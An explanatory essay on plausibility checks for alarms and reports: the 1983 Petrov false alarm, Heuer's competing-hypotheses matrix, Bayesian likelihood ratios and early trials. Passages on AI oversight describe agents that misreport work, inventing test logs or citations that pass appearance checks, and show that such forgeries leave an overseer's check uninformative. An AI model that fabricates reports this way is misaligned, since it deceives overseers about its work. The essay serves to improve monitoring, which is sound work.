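# Checking AI alarms and outputs against what a real event would look like

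## False alarms, fabricated evidence and the 1983 Petrov case

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. His reasoning is probably the best-known example of a plausibility check, which tests an alarm or other evidence by asking what else one would see if the event were real and then looking for it. Intelligence services have written procedures for doing this with more time than Petrov had. People have now proposed applying similar procedures to AI systems' alarms and reports, and having AI systems do some of the checking.

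### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was in charge of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Oko ("eye") satellites. These watched the American missile fields for the heat of a rocket engine. The Soviet Union already had a ring of ground radars, which gave 15 minutes' warning at best, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The new satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30. Petrov's centre had to validate a satellite warning before it went on to the main early-warning command. He knew the machinery well. He told Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, an interview for a Danish newspaper, that he had written the instructions for the technical staff and was standing in for a friend that night.

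A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Four more launches followed, and the display changed to "missile strike". He had to decide whether to confirm an attack or call the alarm false. No rule fixed how long he could think, but every second he took left his leaders less time. According to Libak, he and his crew had 8 to 10 minutes. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) reports that he decided after five. The Kremlin's chiefs would have had about 12 minutes to wake, reach a telephone, take in the news and decide on a counterattack, according to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal.

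Petrov rang his superiors and reported a false alarm, but he told the BBC that he put the odds at 50-50, and told the Sun Journal's interviewer that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, which settled the matter.

The most likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, through the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun at the moment of the alarm. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would have looked much like the hot gas behind a missile. Different clouds catching the light in turn would explain why the system reported five separate launches. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep natural light out, but near the equinox that angle let sunlight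 in. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in another orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second direction, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

### What a real attack would have looked like

Expected signs are the observations that a real event of a given kind would probably produce. For Petrov, the main one was the size of the attack. His training taught him that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, enough to cripple the Soviet Union before it could respond, but the alarm showed only five. He told Libak that he thought the Americans were militant but not suicidal. RFE/RL lists two more reasons: he did not entirely trust the new detection system, and the ground radars were not corroborating the launches.

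These reasons are not equally good. Distrust of the system concerns how often the detector errs, not what an attack looks like. It was well founded, since Oko went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*.

The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence of a false alarm when Petrov made his decision. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. If the satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and the radars 15, a real missile would not have appeared on radar until about 15 minutes after launch. Petrov decided within ten minutes, when the radar screens would have been empty even in a real attack. The absence of a radar signal became informative only later. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world*, an Associated Press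 interview, makes the same point about the delay, though it adds that Petrov knew the radars were more reliable than the satellites.

The absence of a visible missile trail was a better sign of a false alarm, though it gets less attention. According to Libak, a real launch showed up on the centre's monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped trail that grew longer and then vanished behind the curve of the Earth. Petrov had watched American test launches many times and knew the shape. That night the computer had counted five missiles, but nobody could see a trail. A trail should have appeared almost at once if the missiles were real, so its absence was diagnostic, meaning much more probable under a false alarm than under a real attack. According to the BBC interview, a separate group of operators also told Petrov that they had registered no missiles. They were only a support service, however, and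 the protocol required him to decide by the computer's readouts.

Petrov also told the BBC that he distrusted the alert because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking. He doubted that a real target could have got through all of them so cleanly.

### Where the accounts disagree

Petrov told this story often, and his accounts varied, including on whether he rejected the alarm after the first missile alert or after the fifth. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) describes him doubting the first alert and holding to that view through the next four. In the Libak and BBC interviews, he decides only after all five. These versions are close, since he also told Libak that his first thought at the first alert was that a single missile is not a nuclear war. The accounts fit best if he became suspicious at the first alert and decided after the fifth.

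A strike of several hundred missiles also begins with one, so an officer who dismissed the alarm in the first few seconds because it showed too few missiles would have had very little evidence. Petrov's argument that a real strike would involve many more missiles grew stronger with each minute that passed without a sixth.

Accounts also differ on whether his superiors already knew. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that Petrov, by his own later account, refused to pass the alert to Moscow. GBH likewise reports that he logged a malfunction instead of notifying the chain of command. But Petrov told Libak that the duty officer at the next command level had received the alert automatically. When Petrov reached him on the encrypted line, the officer answered, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job." In 2000, Forden and colleagues described automatic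 forwarding only as a possibility. One of them, Pavel Podvig, later told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, without qualification that any launch alert moved up the chain automatically. The interview with Libak is detailed and agrees with Podvig's account of how the system worked, so the popular belief that only Petrov had the warning is probably wrong.

The claim that Petrov alone prevented a war is probably wrong too. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on that information, because Soviet procedure called for several more steps, and for direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before any launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would at least have waited for the radars. But RFE/RL cites Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB head of foreign counterintelligence, who feared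 that leaders obsessed with a surprise attack might have decided to strike first.

Even Petrov's account of his motives varies between interviews. He told GBH's interviewer that he had gone more by gut feeling than by logic, and he told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that he had not wanted to be responsible for a third world war. He told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and simply had to judge how reliable the computer was. He gave all these interviews at least two decades after the event, knowing how it had ended. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, on the errors of intelligence analysts, describes how critics who know the answer to a problem overrate how well they would have handled it. Participants are prone to hindsight bias too. The case illustrates a plausibility check well, but it is poor evidence that such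 checks work, because an officer who reasoned the same way and was wrong would have a very different reputation.

### Two ways to be wrong, and why most alarms are false

An overseer is the person or automated system that decides whether to believe an alarm or output, as Petrov did for the satellite system. An overseer can accept a false positive, which is an alarm for an event that has not happened, or produce a false negative by missing or dismissing a real event. Any habit of doubt that reduces the first mistake risks adding to the second. Checking for expected signs is only as reliable as the overseer's theory of what a real event would look like. If American planners had favoured a small opening strike, say to kill the leadership before the main attack, Petrov's best argument would have led him to dismiss it.

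Operators also face pressure to accept alarms. Petrov believed that his colleagues, career soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, would have passed the alarm on as real. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking "automation bias". The protocol at Serpukhov-15 nearly required it by giving the computer's readout priority over what the operators saw for themselves.

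How much doubt is reasonable depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event occurs among cases of this kind, before anyone considers the new evidence. Suppose a detector hardly ever misses a real attack and hardly ever mistakes something harmless for one. It runs around the clock for years, so it has an enormous number of chances to make that second mistake. Because real attacks almost never happen, most of its alarms will be false even though the detector is very good.

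The American warning system of the period also gave false alarms. It wrongly signalled a Soviet attack in November 1979, and three more malfunctions set it off within months, as Kimball recounts.

Every Cold War warning of a nuclear attack was false, so an overseer who dismissed them all without checking would have been right each time, but would also have missed a real attack. The low base rate is a reason to start out sceptical, but the overseer still needs evidence about the particular alarm to judge whether it is real. The base rate can also be hard to estimate. Three weeks before Petrov's shift, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and parts of the Soviet leadership thought an American attack quite likely that autumn. Someone who shared that belief would have needed much less evidence to accept the alarm as real.

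### Detectors that err and evidence that somebody made up

Oko measured real light and misclassified it, whereas fabricated evidence is something a person or an AI system invented, with or without intent to deceive. American intelligence encountered a human fabrication before the 2003 Iraq war, when the informant known as Curveball made up an account of mobile weapons laboratories.

False alarms and fabricated evidence call for different checks, because a liar can adapt to the person checking, unlike the sunlight that set off Petrov's alarm. A forger who knew what Petrov had learned in training would have invented several hundred missiles. A second instrument with different weaknesses is a strong remedy for a detector's errors, and the extra satellite provided one. But when evidence may be fabricated, its agreement with the expected signs may show only that the fabricator knew them too. The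 overseer then has to look for things the fabricator could not supply, or trace the evidence to its source.

AI fabrications are hard to spot even when nothing like lying is involved. A language model learns from vast amounts of text what citations and test logs normally look like, so when it invents one, it tends to get the form right, with a believable author and a sensible title. The fabrication therefore passes any check of appearance alone. The useful check is whether the cited work exists, or whether anyone ran the logged test.

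Both problems now occur together wherever AI does the monitoring and reporting. Automated detectors scan computer networks, payments and the behaviour of other AI systems for rare events, so the logic of base rates applies fully to them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, report what they did and found, and some of those reports describe work they never did. There are far more alarms and reports than people can investigate one by one, so a person or, increasingly, another model has to decide quickly, and often with little information, which ones deserve a closer look.

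### Where the written techniques came from

A structured analytic technique is a written step-by-step procedure that intelligence analysts use to test their judgments. Much of the idea goes back to Richards Heuer. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, he was an operations officer at the agency from 1951 to 1975, worked on methods in its analytic directorate until 1979, and then advised on them as a consultant for decades. He had read the cognitive psychology of the 1960s and 1970s and asked what it implied for people who assess foreign governments from limited, ambiguous information. The CIA collected the results in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). The book's introduction, *Improving Intelligence Analysis at CIA* (Davis, 1999), describes the aim as helping analysts compensate for the limits of the human mind. Heuer's best-known procedure, Analysis of Competing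 Hypotheses (ACH), rates how well each item of evidence fits each rival explanation and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

Two failures turned this from one man's teaching into official policy. The failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a major false negative. The judgment the following year that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons was a false positive, partly based on fabricated evidence. In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out alternative analysis and met proper standards of analytic tradecraft. Agencies then added structured techniques to their analysts' training. Congress acted in response to the two failures and had very few controlled trials of the techniques to draw on.

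The evidence gathered since then varies widely in strength. Probability theory can establish what a sound check should do, but not whether people or models manage to do it. Controlled trials compare analysts who use a technique with analysts who do not, usually on invented problems with known answers. Surveys record whether analysts use the techniques, and reviews of finished intelligence look for any difference in quality. Experiments with time limits and machine advice come closest to Petrov's situation, and other experiments test language models in the role of overseer. Case reports are more realistic than laboratory work, but they share a weakness with Petrov's story, because people choose memorable cases and write about them already knowing the answer.

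## How the checks work and what probability theory says of them

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of his book that sets out the ACH procedure, Heuer describes analysts who pick the answer that looks most likely, find that the evidence supports it and look no further. They never discover that most of the same evidence also fits other answers. He designed ACH to break this habit by making analysts compare the answers side by side before they favour one.

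Suppose an automated monitor reports a large transfer of a company's files at 3 a.m. An overseer with a few hours could use Heuer's eight steps to assess the alarm.

Step 1 is to list the possible explanations, preferably with people from different backgrounds, because individuals are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Here they might be a thief, a legitimate overnight job such as a backup, and a fault in the monitor. Heuer thought more than seven would be hard to manage. He also distinguished disproved explanations, which some evidence contradicts, from unproven ones, which no evidence yet supports. The overseer should discard only the disproved ones. Heuer's example of an explanation people discard too early is deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little sign of it.

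In step 2 the overseer lists the evidence, which for Heuer includes the analyst's own assumptions and things that are missing. For each explanation, the overseer works out what signs to expect if it were true. A sign may be missing because the event did not happen, because the sign is hard to observe, because someone is hiding it, or because nobody has looked.

Step 3, which Heuer considered perhaps the most important, is to make a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The overseer fills it in row by row, marking how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

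| Evidence | Thief | Overnight job | Faulty monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reports a large transfer | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| A separate traffic log shows the same transfer | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |
| The log gives a destination outside the company | consistent | inconsistent | not applicable |
| The schedule lists no backup for that night | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |

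The first row fits every explanation, so it cannot help the overseer choose between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. In step 4, the overseer moves this row to a separate list and rewords or merges explanations where the table shows a need to.

In step 5 the overseer reads down the columns and tries to reject explanations rather than confirm them. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely. Here that is the thief, which has none, while the faulty monitor has one and the overnight job has two.

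In step 6 the overseer looks for the few items that the conclusion depends on and asks what would follow if they were wrong. The traffic log is an obvious one. If the log and the monitor get their data from the same probe, one broken probe could produce both readings, and the overseer would lose the only evidence that the monitor isn't faulty.

Step 7 is to report the relative likelihood of all the explanations, including the rejected ones. In step 8, the overseer names in advance what would change the assessment, such as a notice from the monitor's maker about a known bug.

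### Four shorter checks

Even this small table required 12 judgments, and a realistic case could need dozens. Intelligence services also teach shorter techniques, most of which cover one part of ACH.

An indicator list turns Heuer's last step into a routine. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe it as a pre-established set of observable things that analysts review periodically to track events and catch unexpected changes. For file theft, the list might include a login from an unfamiliar country and the deletion of access records. Analysts should write the list before the event, because afterwards they can easily decide that whatever turned up was what they should have expected. Most of the slow thinking happens in advance, so an overseer with only minutes can still use the list. But people base such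 lists on attacks they already know about, and a new kind of attack may show none of the listed signs.

Some signs also fit more than one explanation. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives the example of a government that recalls its diplomats or puts its forces on alert. It might do either because it intends to start a war or because it hopes to prevent one.

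A key assumptions check identifies what an analyst has been taking for granted. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* gives a version from a textbook by Beebe and Pherson. A group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions on a whiteboard, criticises them, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and revises the list. Petrov's belief that an American first strike would be enormous would have been a good candidate for this check. Nobody had ever seen a nuclear first strike, so the belief was based entirely on what Soviet officers thought they knew of American plans.

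Source grading rates the source separately from the particular piece of information, because people easily confuse the two. NATO forces grade the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. They grade the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth. F6 therefore means that they cannot judge either one, not that the report is the worst kind, and it may well be the right grade for the first report from an unknown source.

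The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) explains why the two grades are kept separate. An excellent source can openly pass on third- or fourth-hand information, while a source with a poor record occasionally has something critical. The primer therefore advises analysts to finish judging the information before relating it to its source. It also warns of circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and looks like several claims. This is a problem for grade 1, because confirmation by other sources is weak evidence if they all got the story from the first one. The same is true of five AI-written summaries of one mistaken web page.

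The deception checklist comes from Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. According to The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, it has four parts, each with an acronym:

- Motive, opportunity and means (MOM). IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* lists the questions: what the source stands to gain or lose, whether it controls the flow of information, and whether it has the resources and skill to deceive.
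- Past opposition practices (POP), meaning whether this opponent has deceived before, and how.
- Manipulability of sources (MOSES). An honest source can pass on a lie if a deceiver is able to get at it.
- Evaluation of evidence (EVE), which covers the material itself and whether anything independent supports or contradicts it.

Pherson had human opponents in mind. A language model that invents a test log may have no motive in the ordinary sense, so finding none should not reassure anyone. It is more useful to ask whether the model can write a convincing log and whether it has invented things before.

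### Bayes' rule and an invented alarm

None of these procedures includes a way to work out how far a given sign should change the overseer's mind. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, does. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, writes it in the form that is easiest to use here:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the chance that the event is real divided by the chance that it is not, before the new evidence comes in. An overseer gets them from the base rate. The posterior odds are the same thing afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which Navarro calls the Bayes factor, is how probable the observation is if the event is real, divided by how probable it is if the event is not. With R for a real event, F for a false alarm and E for the observation, the full rule is:

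P(R|E) / P(F|E) = [P(E|R) / P(E|F)] × [P(R) / P(F)]

A ratio above 1 favours a real event and a ratio below 1 favours a false alarm. Diagnostic evidence has a ratio far from 1 in either direction.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the file-theft monitor's alarms is real. A second sensor, which works in a different way, confirms 95% of real thefts and 2% of false alarms. The prior odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio when the second sensor confirms it is 0.95 divided by 0.02, or 47.5. Multiplying them gives odds of 47.5 to 999, so the probability of a theft is only about 4.5%, even though many people would feel nearly certain of one after the second sensor's confirmation.

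Out of 100,000 alarms, 100 are real and 99,900 are false. The second sensor confirms 95 of the real ones and 1,998 of the false ones, so 95 of the 2,093 confirmed alarms, or about 4.5%, are real. An overseer who concludes that a confirmed alarm is 95% likely to be real because the sensor is 95% accurate commits the base-rate fallacy. Dethier defines this as confusing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

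The confirmation is still valuable because it raises the chance of a theft from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22. That probably justifies waking somebody up, though perhaps not shutting down the company's network. Bayes' rule gives only the probability, so the overseer still has to weigh how much harm each mistake would do.

If the second sensor does not confirm the alarm, the ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.98, or about 0.05, and the chance of a real theft drops to about 1 in 20,000. Dismissing any single unconfirmed alarm is therefore nearly always correct. But of the 100,000 alarms, 97,907 are unconfirmed, and these include 5 of the 100 real thefts, so an overseer who ignores every unconfirmed alarm will miss one real theft in twenty.

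If a third sensor with the same error rates also confirmed the alarm, the probability that the alarm is real would rise from 4.5% to about 69%, provided the third sensor's mistakes were independent of the second's. If the two always made the same mistakes, the third would add no information. The probability also depends heavily on the base rate. If one alarm in ten were real, the second sensor's confirmation would raise the probability to 84% without a third sensor.

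Overseers will often have to get the likelihood ratio from someone else, such as the sensor's maker or another AI system. Lund (2022), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discusses the same situation in court. Forensic texts often imply that decision makers should multiply their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio, which Lund describes as a hybrid modification of Bayes' rule. This is risky because the expert's ratio depends on assumptions and information that the decision maker may not share. For example, if the sensor's maker measured that 2% on quiet office networks, it may be quite wrong for a busy data centre.

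Now suppose an AI agent may be trying to fool the overseer. It reports that it has run a set of tests and attaches the log. Real test runs produce a plausible log 95% of the time. If an agent that skipped the tests can also produce a plausible log 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and checking whether the log looks plausible gives the overseer no evidence about whether the agent ran the tests.

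Even a modest risk of forgery weakens a strong sign. If there is a 10% chance that somebody is sending the overseer a forged confirmation from the second sensor, whether or not the event is real, a confirmation arrives in 95.5% of real cases and 11.8% of false ones. The ratio between these rates falls from 47.5 to about 8. A better sensor would hardly help, because most false confirmations now come from the forger, and even a perfect sensor would raise the ratio only to 10.

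The deception checklist helps estimate that 10%. Its questions about motive, means and past practice concern how likely a forgery is before anyone looks at the evidence. Hampson (2026) likewise puts motive and opportunity under prior probabilities in a Bayesian checklist for legal evidence.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Overseers rarely have figures as precise as 95% and 2%. Political scientists who use process tracing, which means testing explanations of a single case against detailed evidence of how it unfolded, have rougher categories for the same idea. A "hoop test" looks for a sign that the event must show. An explanation that fails the test is ruled out, but passing proves little. A "smoking gun" is a sign that almost nothing else would produce. Finding one nearly settles the matter, but failing to find one means much less, because the event can often happen without leaving such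 a sign.

In Bayesian terms, a hoop-test sign has a probability close to 1 if the event is real, so its absence has a very small likelihood ratio. A smoking gun has a probability close to 0 if the event is not real, so its presence has a very large one. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) gives an example close to a smoking gun, without using the term. In its invented case of a terrorist plot against Iranian oil facilities, one item of evidence has a probability of 70% if the target is a pipeline and 1% if it is not. Seeing that evidence multiplies the odds that the target is a pipeline by 70, while not seeing it only cuts them to about a third.

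For Petrov, the missing missile trail was a failed hoop test, but the empty radar screen was not, because when he had to decide, the screen was still about as likely to be empty in a real attack as in a false alarm (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Checking whether a cited work exists is also a strict hoop test, since a genuine citation should almost always lead to a document. Passing proves little, because the document may not support the claim.

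A hoop test fails when somebody can hide the sign it looks for. Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term. Heuer thought that this confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. He wanted analysts who were tempted to write that there is no evidence of something to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true. A country preparing a nuclear test in secret would try to hide the signs. If it hides them well, a satellite photograph that shows no preparations is nearly as likely with a test on the way as without one, so the analyst should hardly change the odds of a test.

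### The five-missile argument in numbers

Petrov's best-known argument, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, is also a hoop test. Its strength depends on how certain we are that a real first strike would be large.

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Suppose half of all false alarms in a system like Oko would show only a handful of launches, and the officer thinks only 1% of real attacks would appear that small in the minutes available. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 0.02, so the count of five divides the odds of a real attack by fifty. The table gives the result for officers with other beliefs about American plans. Its last two columns start from different views of how likely a real attack was before anyone counted the missiles.

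| Chance that a real attack would show about five missiles | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a real attack, starting from 1 in 100 | Chance of a real attack, starting from 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | about 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2 | about 1 in 500 | 17% |
| 30% | 0.6 | about 1 in 170 | 38% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

All of these officers see the same screen. The officer in the top row can dismiss the alarm with some confidence, even if he previously thought war was as likely as not. The officer in the bottom row learns nothing from the count.

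Soviet leaders in 1983 had some reason to think a small opening strike more likely than Petrov did, which would put them nearer the bottom of the table. The United States was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and they feared that a few of these could kill them within minutes, before they could order a reply. An officer who took this seriously might have put the chance of a small opening strike at 30%. By the table's figures, Petrov's argument would then have been weak.

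But a small strike on the leadership would not necessarily look like five launches from Montana. A missile from an American silo takes about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, so it is a poor weapon for killing leaders by surprise. The Pershings would have come from Europe, and Petrov's satellites were watching the American missile fields. Suppose that 30% of real attacks would be small, that only a tenth of those would come from the silos, and that 1% of large attacks would have shown just five missiles by the time Petrov had to decide. The chance that a real attack would look like what he saw is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 3.7%. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, so the odds of a real attack still fall by a factor of more than 13.

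Petrov's conclusion therefore holds up fairly well against the possibility of a small strike. He usually cited only the number of missiles, but the argument is stronger when it also considers the launch site. That argument is only as good as the guess that planners of a small strike would have avoided the silos. An officer who doubted that guess could change the one-tenth and see how much the answer changed.

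### Where ACH departs from Bayes

ACH has much in common with Bayes' rule. Heuer suggests that analysts who want numbers in their matrix estimate, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Likelihood ratios are calculated from these same probabilities. He is also right to set aside evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis, since its likelihood ratio is 1. Problems arise mainly when analysts add up the matrix.

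In the scored version of ACH, analysts rate each item of evidence from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent) and total only the negative ratings. Suppose hypothesis A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five items, while hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so B ranks higher, even though four of the five items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B.

Comparing this with Bayes' rule requires assigning probabilities to the ratings. Suppose a rating of 2 means the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the hypothesis were true, 1 means 60%, 0 means 40%, −1 means 20% and −2 means 5%. If the five items are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is about 2.0% under A and 0.8% under B. Starting from even odds, A is more than twice as likely as B, so the choice of B under ACH is wrong. The result changes if −2 means something close to impossible.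 B becomes more likely once the item rated −2 under A has less than about a 1.9% chance under that hypothesis. Heuer's emphasis on inconsistency is therefore sound for strict hoop tests, where one failure outweighs a lot of consistent evidence, but not for ordinary evidence that fits a hypothesis only slightly badly.

ACH also ignores the base rate. The National Research Council objects that the method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was at the outset. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) adds that ACH's results will diverge from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others. Alarms for rare events are an extreme case. In a matrix with two columns, "real theft" and "false alarm", the second sensor's confirmation is consistent with a real theft and inconsistent with a false alarm, so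 ACH favours a real theft even though the correct probability of one is 4.5%.

Valtorta and colleagues read Heuer as insisting that analysts specify their prior beliefs, but none of his eight steps includes a place to record them. An analyst could enter the base rate as a row of the matrix, since Heuer counts assumptions as evidence. Even then, odds of 999 to 1 against a hypothesis would score −2, the same as any other strong objection.

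Dhami and colleagues also complain that ACH is vague about what makes evidence consistent with a hypothesis. The word could mean that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true, or only that it is possible. The second sensor confirms 2% of false alarms, so a cautious analyst might mark its confirmation as consistent with a false alarm. The confirmation would then be consistent with both hypotheses, and the analyst would remove it as worthless in step 4, even though its likelihood ratio is 47.5.

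Another weakness of ACH is that it treats related items of evidence as independent. Valtorta and colleagues found this by redrawing the ACH matrix as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect the probability of which others. Its arrows run only from hypotheses to evidence, so it cannot show that one item of evidence depends on another. They consider this a particularly serious problem with rumours and deception. Three reports from one informant, for example, fill three rows and count three times.

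An overseer who uses Bayes' rule carelessly can still count the same evidence more than once. Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 5. Three independent reports together have a ratio of 125, but if the second and third only repeat the first, the ratio is still 5. The overseer has to ask how probable the second report is given the first. Valtorta and colleagues handle this by adding intermediate items to the network, such as a common cause behind several pieces of evidence. They had not yet tested the method with working analysts.

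### In defence of the matrix

Heuer would probably have accepted some of this. He called the count of minuses only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than the rest, and he told his readers, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." On this view, ACH is an aid to thinking, and it succeeds if it leads analysts to consider an explanation they would have skipped, or to notice that their confidence rests on two items out of thirty.

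The matrix also leaves a record, so a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can find the cell where the disagreement starts. This is hard to do with an essay and impossible with a hunch. A person could do the same with an AI system that checks alarms, if the system filled in a matrix that the person could inspect.

If analysts disagree with what the matrix shows, Heuer tells them that they must have left something out and should go back and add it. This is sensible when they have forgotten something, but an analyst can also keep adding rows until the matrix matches a conclusion reached before building it. The record then shows how the analyst justified the judgment, which may have little to do with how the analyst made it.

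A more practical defence is that Bayes' rule needs numbers and analysts seldom have them. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the most authoritative American assessments, has declined to give precise figures, saying they would "imply more rigor than we intend". The National Research Council disagrees, arguing that analysts can give a range, such as a 60 to 70% chance of early elections, or show how the answer changes when an assumption does. It also cites earlier uses of Bayes' rule in intelligence work, including one on the Cuban missile crisis. Rough numbers are often enough. An overseer who knows only that between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 alarms are real can see that, after one confirmation from a sensor like the one above, a false alarm is still much more likely than a real event.

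### The argument for the best explanation

Niemoczynski (2025) argues in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, that analysts should replace ACH with inference to the best explanation rather than with Bayes' rule. In this method, which philosophers call abduction, analysts choose the hypothesis that makes most sense of all the evidence together.

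Niemoczynski mainly objects that ACH misuses the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of falsification. If a theory implies that we should observe something and we don't, we can logically reject the theory. But this doesn't show that the surviving theories are true or even likely, because they may not have been given a test that could refute them. He argues that treating the least contradicted hypothesis as the most probable is therefore an appeal to ignorance.

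Under Bayes' rule, ruling out one hypothesis makes the others more probable, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But this works only if the list of hypotheses is complete. If the true explanation is missing, each rejection adds undeserved confidence to the wrong ones that remain. This is why Heuer's first step, identifying the possible hypotheses, matters so much.

Niemoczynski illustrates his alternative, the Abductive Hypothesis Matrix, with an invented case in which analysts must decide whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons. They have seismic signals that could come from a test or an earthquake, and nobody has detected radioactive isotopes. Satellite images show more construction at known test sites, and informants hint at covert activity. The region also has a history of earthquakes. The analysts rate from 1 to 5 how well each hypothesis fits each item, then add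 up the ratings. Concealed testing gets 20 points, natural seismic activity 15 and no testing 11. Niemoczynski reckons that analysts using ACH would instead choose natural seismic activity, because two items count against it, compared with three against each of the others.

The new matrix fixes one fault by counting supporting evidence. Extra building at a test site is more probable if tests are going on, and an analyst who totals only the minuses ignores this. But like the old matrix, the new one leaves out base rates and adds up related items as if they were independent. It also has a flaw of its own in this example, because two of the three hypotheses overlap. If the tremors are natural, India is not testing, so the support for India's innocence is split between those two hypotheses.

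Niemoczynski reasons that India would not allow evidence of its tests to get out, so the missing isotopes are consistent with concealed testing. That is a good reason not to reject the hypothesis, and Heuer had used India's real tests to make the same point. But the missing isotopes can never be a reason to favour it. Isotopes from a test are certain to be absent if there was no test, and at best usually absent if there was a concealed one, so the likelihood ratio for concealed testing cannot exceed 1, however skilled the concealment. More generally, if finding a sign would raise the probability of an event, then looking for it and not finding it must lower that probability, at least slightly. An overseer who counts the sign as evidence of an attack, and its absence as evidence of a well-hidden attack, is no longer testing whether an attack happened.

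Niemoczynski supports the new matrix with this worked example and leaves trials of it to future research.

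## Controlled trials with human analysts

Researchers have tested ACH on people in about a dozen experiments since 2000. The better trials randomly assigned people to work with or without it, so the two groups were unlikely to differ much in other ways. The earliest experiments gave ACH some support, but most of the later ones, which were generally larger, found no benefit.

### Early support from small experiments

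In January 2000, the Joint Military Intelligence College published what was apparently the first test of ACH, run by Robert Folker, a master sergeant in the US Air Force. He compared ACH with less formal approaches, and his results were mixed. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) notes that ACH helped his analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another, and that both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists summarized the results more favorably, saying he found that ACH offered significant advantages.

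ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Cheikes and colleagues wanted to test for this bias directly, and on a harder problem. Their experiment is better known from the 2008 journal version, with Paul Lehner as first author.

The researchers recruited 24 employees of a large research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa had exploded in April 1989. The Navy had three explanations. A crewman might have rammed the bags of powder into the gun too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device to kill himself and others. Nobody has settled the question, so the researchers could find plausible evidence for all three. Participants read 60 items in four batches. The first two batches favoured the ramming and planted-device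 explanations. The last two contained a good deal of evidence against both, which left friction as the strongest explanation in the researchers' judgment.

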